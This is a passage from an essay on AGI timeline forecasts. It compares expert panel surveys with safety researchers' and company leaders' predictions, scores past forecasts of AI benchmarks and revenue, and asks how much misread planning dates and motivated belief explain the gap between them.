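| Lifland | April 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2033 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Same as Lifland's | About mid-2029 |

The LEAP medians are later than they look because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Their unconditional chance for 2039 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts'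 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, or roughly 2057. Ord gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2038, one year before the experts reach 20%.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all their non-physical work, in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Wording matters too. The AI researchers' median forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement were 69 years apart, and Sarma and colleagues note that changing how a question is framed can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Estimates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and that the analyst has to choose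 how to fit a curve to each set and how to combine thousands of curves into one.

Still, different definitions probably don't explain a gap of 20 years or more, since Ord's milestone is also demanding. Safety researchers who give probabilities expect much earlier dates than the experts on these panels, so people mistaking plans for beliefs can't be the whole explanation. The researchers' dates are closer to those from other forecasting methods. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, close to Ord's and Lifland's.

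People can misread probabilities as well as plans. In the first LEAP results, FRI reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and develops new cures for cancer. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the EA Forum (a website for the effective altruism community), objected that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. FRI corrected the wording in its report, but in December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still presented the figure as a 23% chance.

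### Polls of the safety community

Polls on the same forum come closer to measuring what people concerned about AI risk believe, but the answers are hard to interpret. In *Quick polls on AI timelines*, a reader noticed that the software had displayed one person's vote as "70% 2026", although the voter meant that some of the poll's "crazy" events would happen by 2029. In another discussion there, *Propose a debate topic*, a commenter thought that the community's median timeline was reasonable and that only some organisations and individuals, such as those behind *AI 2027*, had tended to extremes. If so, the views of the best-known people are a misleading guide to what the rest believe. This is plausible, since people with alarming dates have more reason to publish them, but nobody seems to have checked it with a proper sample.

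Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to favour short or long timelines at a given set of probabilities. His tentative answer was to act on the 30th percentile, the date by which a planner gives AGI a 30% chance. He also asked EA Forum readers to mark on a slider which timelines they would act on. Almost all other surveys ask when AI will arrive, so they can't show how far people's plans depart from their expectations.

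He argues that the date to plan for can depend on how dangerous the planner thinks AI is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely may believe that most of the remaining danger comes from AGI arriving unusually early, so the typical catastrophe might happen at the 20th percentile of her timeline. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very likely may conclude that humanity survives mainly if AGI comes late, and so put more effort into late dates. A very worried researcher could therefore plan for a later date than a calm one with the same timeline.

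Delaney's suggestion allows an estimate of how much of the apparent bias misread plans could explain. On the log-normal curve fitted to Ord's forecast, the 30th percentile falls about seven years out, in 2033. Suppose a researcher with this forecast plans for 2033, and an observer who shares the LEAP experts' forecast of 2057 mistakes her planning date for her prediction. He sees a gap of 24 years. After she explains that her median is 2038, a gap of 19 years remains, so the misreading accounts for five years, or about a fifth of the apparent bias.

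Misreading would explain even less for someone with Kokotajlo's forecast early this year, when his median was 2030 and his 30th percentile fell in early 2029. The observer would see a gap of about 28 years, of which only one or two came from planning for a date before the median. Misreading would explain more for someone with a broad forecast who planned for her 20th percentile. With Ord's curve, she would plan for 2031, and misreading would account for seven of the 26 years.

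These shares depend on comparing dates for different milestones, and a stricter definition of AGI would lengthen the remaining gap. They also leave out people who read a planning date as near certain, who would misjudge the researcher by more than the difference in dates suggests. But the calculation shows why misreading can't explain most of the apparent bias when the researchers' actual beliefs are early.

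### How the forecasts have turned out

Safety researchers might still be right, and everyone else's dates too late. Forecasts of AGI itself can't settle this yet, but forecasts of nearer events can provide some evidence.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted events related to the largest risks to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities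 that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The tournament gives little reason to trust either group over the other about AGI.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who took a leader's prediction for the next six months and assumed it would come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

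He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so some of his own forecasts are on record.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
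| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but still underestimated it. Of his five panel forecasts, three had outcomes within his stated range and two were much too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

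AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million award, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%. The most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance of AI solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040 at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter had put it at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger.

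Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that when benchmark scores are still low, moving from 2% to 4% is as large a step as moving from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake involves wanting AGI to come sooner or later.

### Why the scores don't settle it

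Todd has a stake in the result. He wrote the March 2025 80,000 Hours article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he has a new book on choosing a career as AI advances. In an earlier comment, he said that in his experience people were most likely to take AI risk seriously if they believed "that powerful AI might happen soon". He therefore has the sort of motive critics describe, though he states it openly. He also reports his misses, but admitting that his forecasts were too slow helps his case that AI is moving fast.

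Others have scored forecasts and found less one-sided errors. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also close on several other tests and far too low only on a test of hacking skill, which it underestimated by 20 percentage points. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong, although the clear misses in this survey were again underestimates.

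Company leaders look worse on their boldest claims. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. When the deadline passed, it was writing about 40%, and a smaller share of the code that companies put into use, according to *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*. As of September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one hit and four misses among settled predictions. Three of the misses came from company leaders. They were Amodei's prediction, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which favours failures, and it marks a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would count it as nearly right.

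Both ways of scoring suggest that the leaders' dates are early. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. If Todd's rule also held over longer periods, which he doesn't claim, powerful AI would arrive between late 2026 and early 2031. Even the end of that range is more than 15 years before the LEAP experts' median.

Success in forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions but badly calibrated on vague long-term ones. The results in Todd's table also aren't independent, because the same few models produced all of them, so one surprisingly strong year made many forecasts look slow at once. FrontierMath has a further problem, because OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed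 learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a strong score. But Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, which access to the answers can't explain, so the advance in mathematics is real.

Even a perfect record wouldn't prove that someone reasons well. A group that always predicts fast progress, whatever the evidence, will be right in every period that turns out fast. A group that weighs the evidence might predict fast progress in nine out of ten fast periods and two out of ten slow ones. After a fast period, the first group would have the better record. Its disregard for evidence would show only in a slow period, when it would be wrong every time and the careful group one time in five.

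Todd's scoring covered a period of fast progress. The best evidence of how safety researchers behave when progress looks slower comes from 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI medians later, before moving them earlier again in 2026. People who believed in early dates only because it was useful would have had little reason to move them later. This counts against a bias so strong that forecasters ignore evidence, but it doesn't rule out a constant tilt. Suppose the evidence supported medians of 2036, then 2039, then 2035, and a forecaster always landed four years early. She would report 2032, 2035 and 2031, so her revisions would be the right size even though every date was four years too early.

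Other groups have also raised their expectations of AI, which favours the view that safety researchers were responding to real evidence. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked the same people to rate AI's technological importance by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the group that had been more sceptical moved further. Few of the people surveyed could profit from the change. The shift was modest, though, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answers. In the same spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, so the group Todd found slowest is no longer the most sceptical on every question.

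### Who was misread, and who believes it

The confusion explains much of how safety work looks from outside. Critics who rely on press coverage like that of Google DeepMind's paper will think the field is more certain than it is. For an individual researcher with a broad forecast like Ord's, misreading might account for a fifth to a quarter of the gap between the date she seems to expect and the date LEAP's experts expect. The rest of the gap is real disagreement about when AI will arrive.

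Funders probably gain most from the distinction, because an outsider who mistakes a budget weighted by leverage for a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Coefficient Giving hasn't put a probability on its shortened timelines, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lean towards early dates comes from belief.

Some safety researchers really believe their early dates, and the record of the last 18 months fits a good reading of the evidence better than wishful or fearful thinking. Forecasts that have come due usually underestimated progress. Self-selection almost certainly contributes to the early dates, but it can't explain people like Lifland, whose median date for AGI was still near 2060 in 2021. Motivated belief could still be shifting anyone's forecast by a few years in either direction, and nothing measured so far would reveal it.

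The confusion is least able to explain early dates from AI companies. Anthropic is the only AI company with an official timeline for AGI, according to the safety research group Redwood Research, and its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that its view was still roughly the same. Anthropic presents that timeline as a forecast, and Shane Legg's even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 are a forecast too. Company leaders have the largest financial interest in early dates, and theirs are the only forecasts in Todd's comparison that ran too early as a group. Their misses have mostly been a matter of months or a few years, while the researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a famous proof seem to have missed by far more. Even so, if motivated reasoning is distorting anyone's dates, it is most likely distorting those of company leaders.
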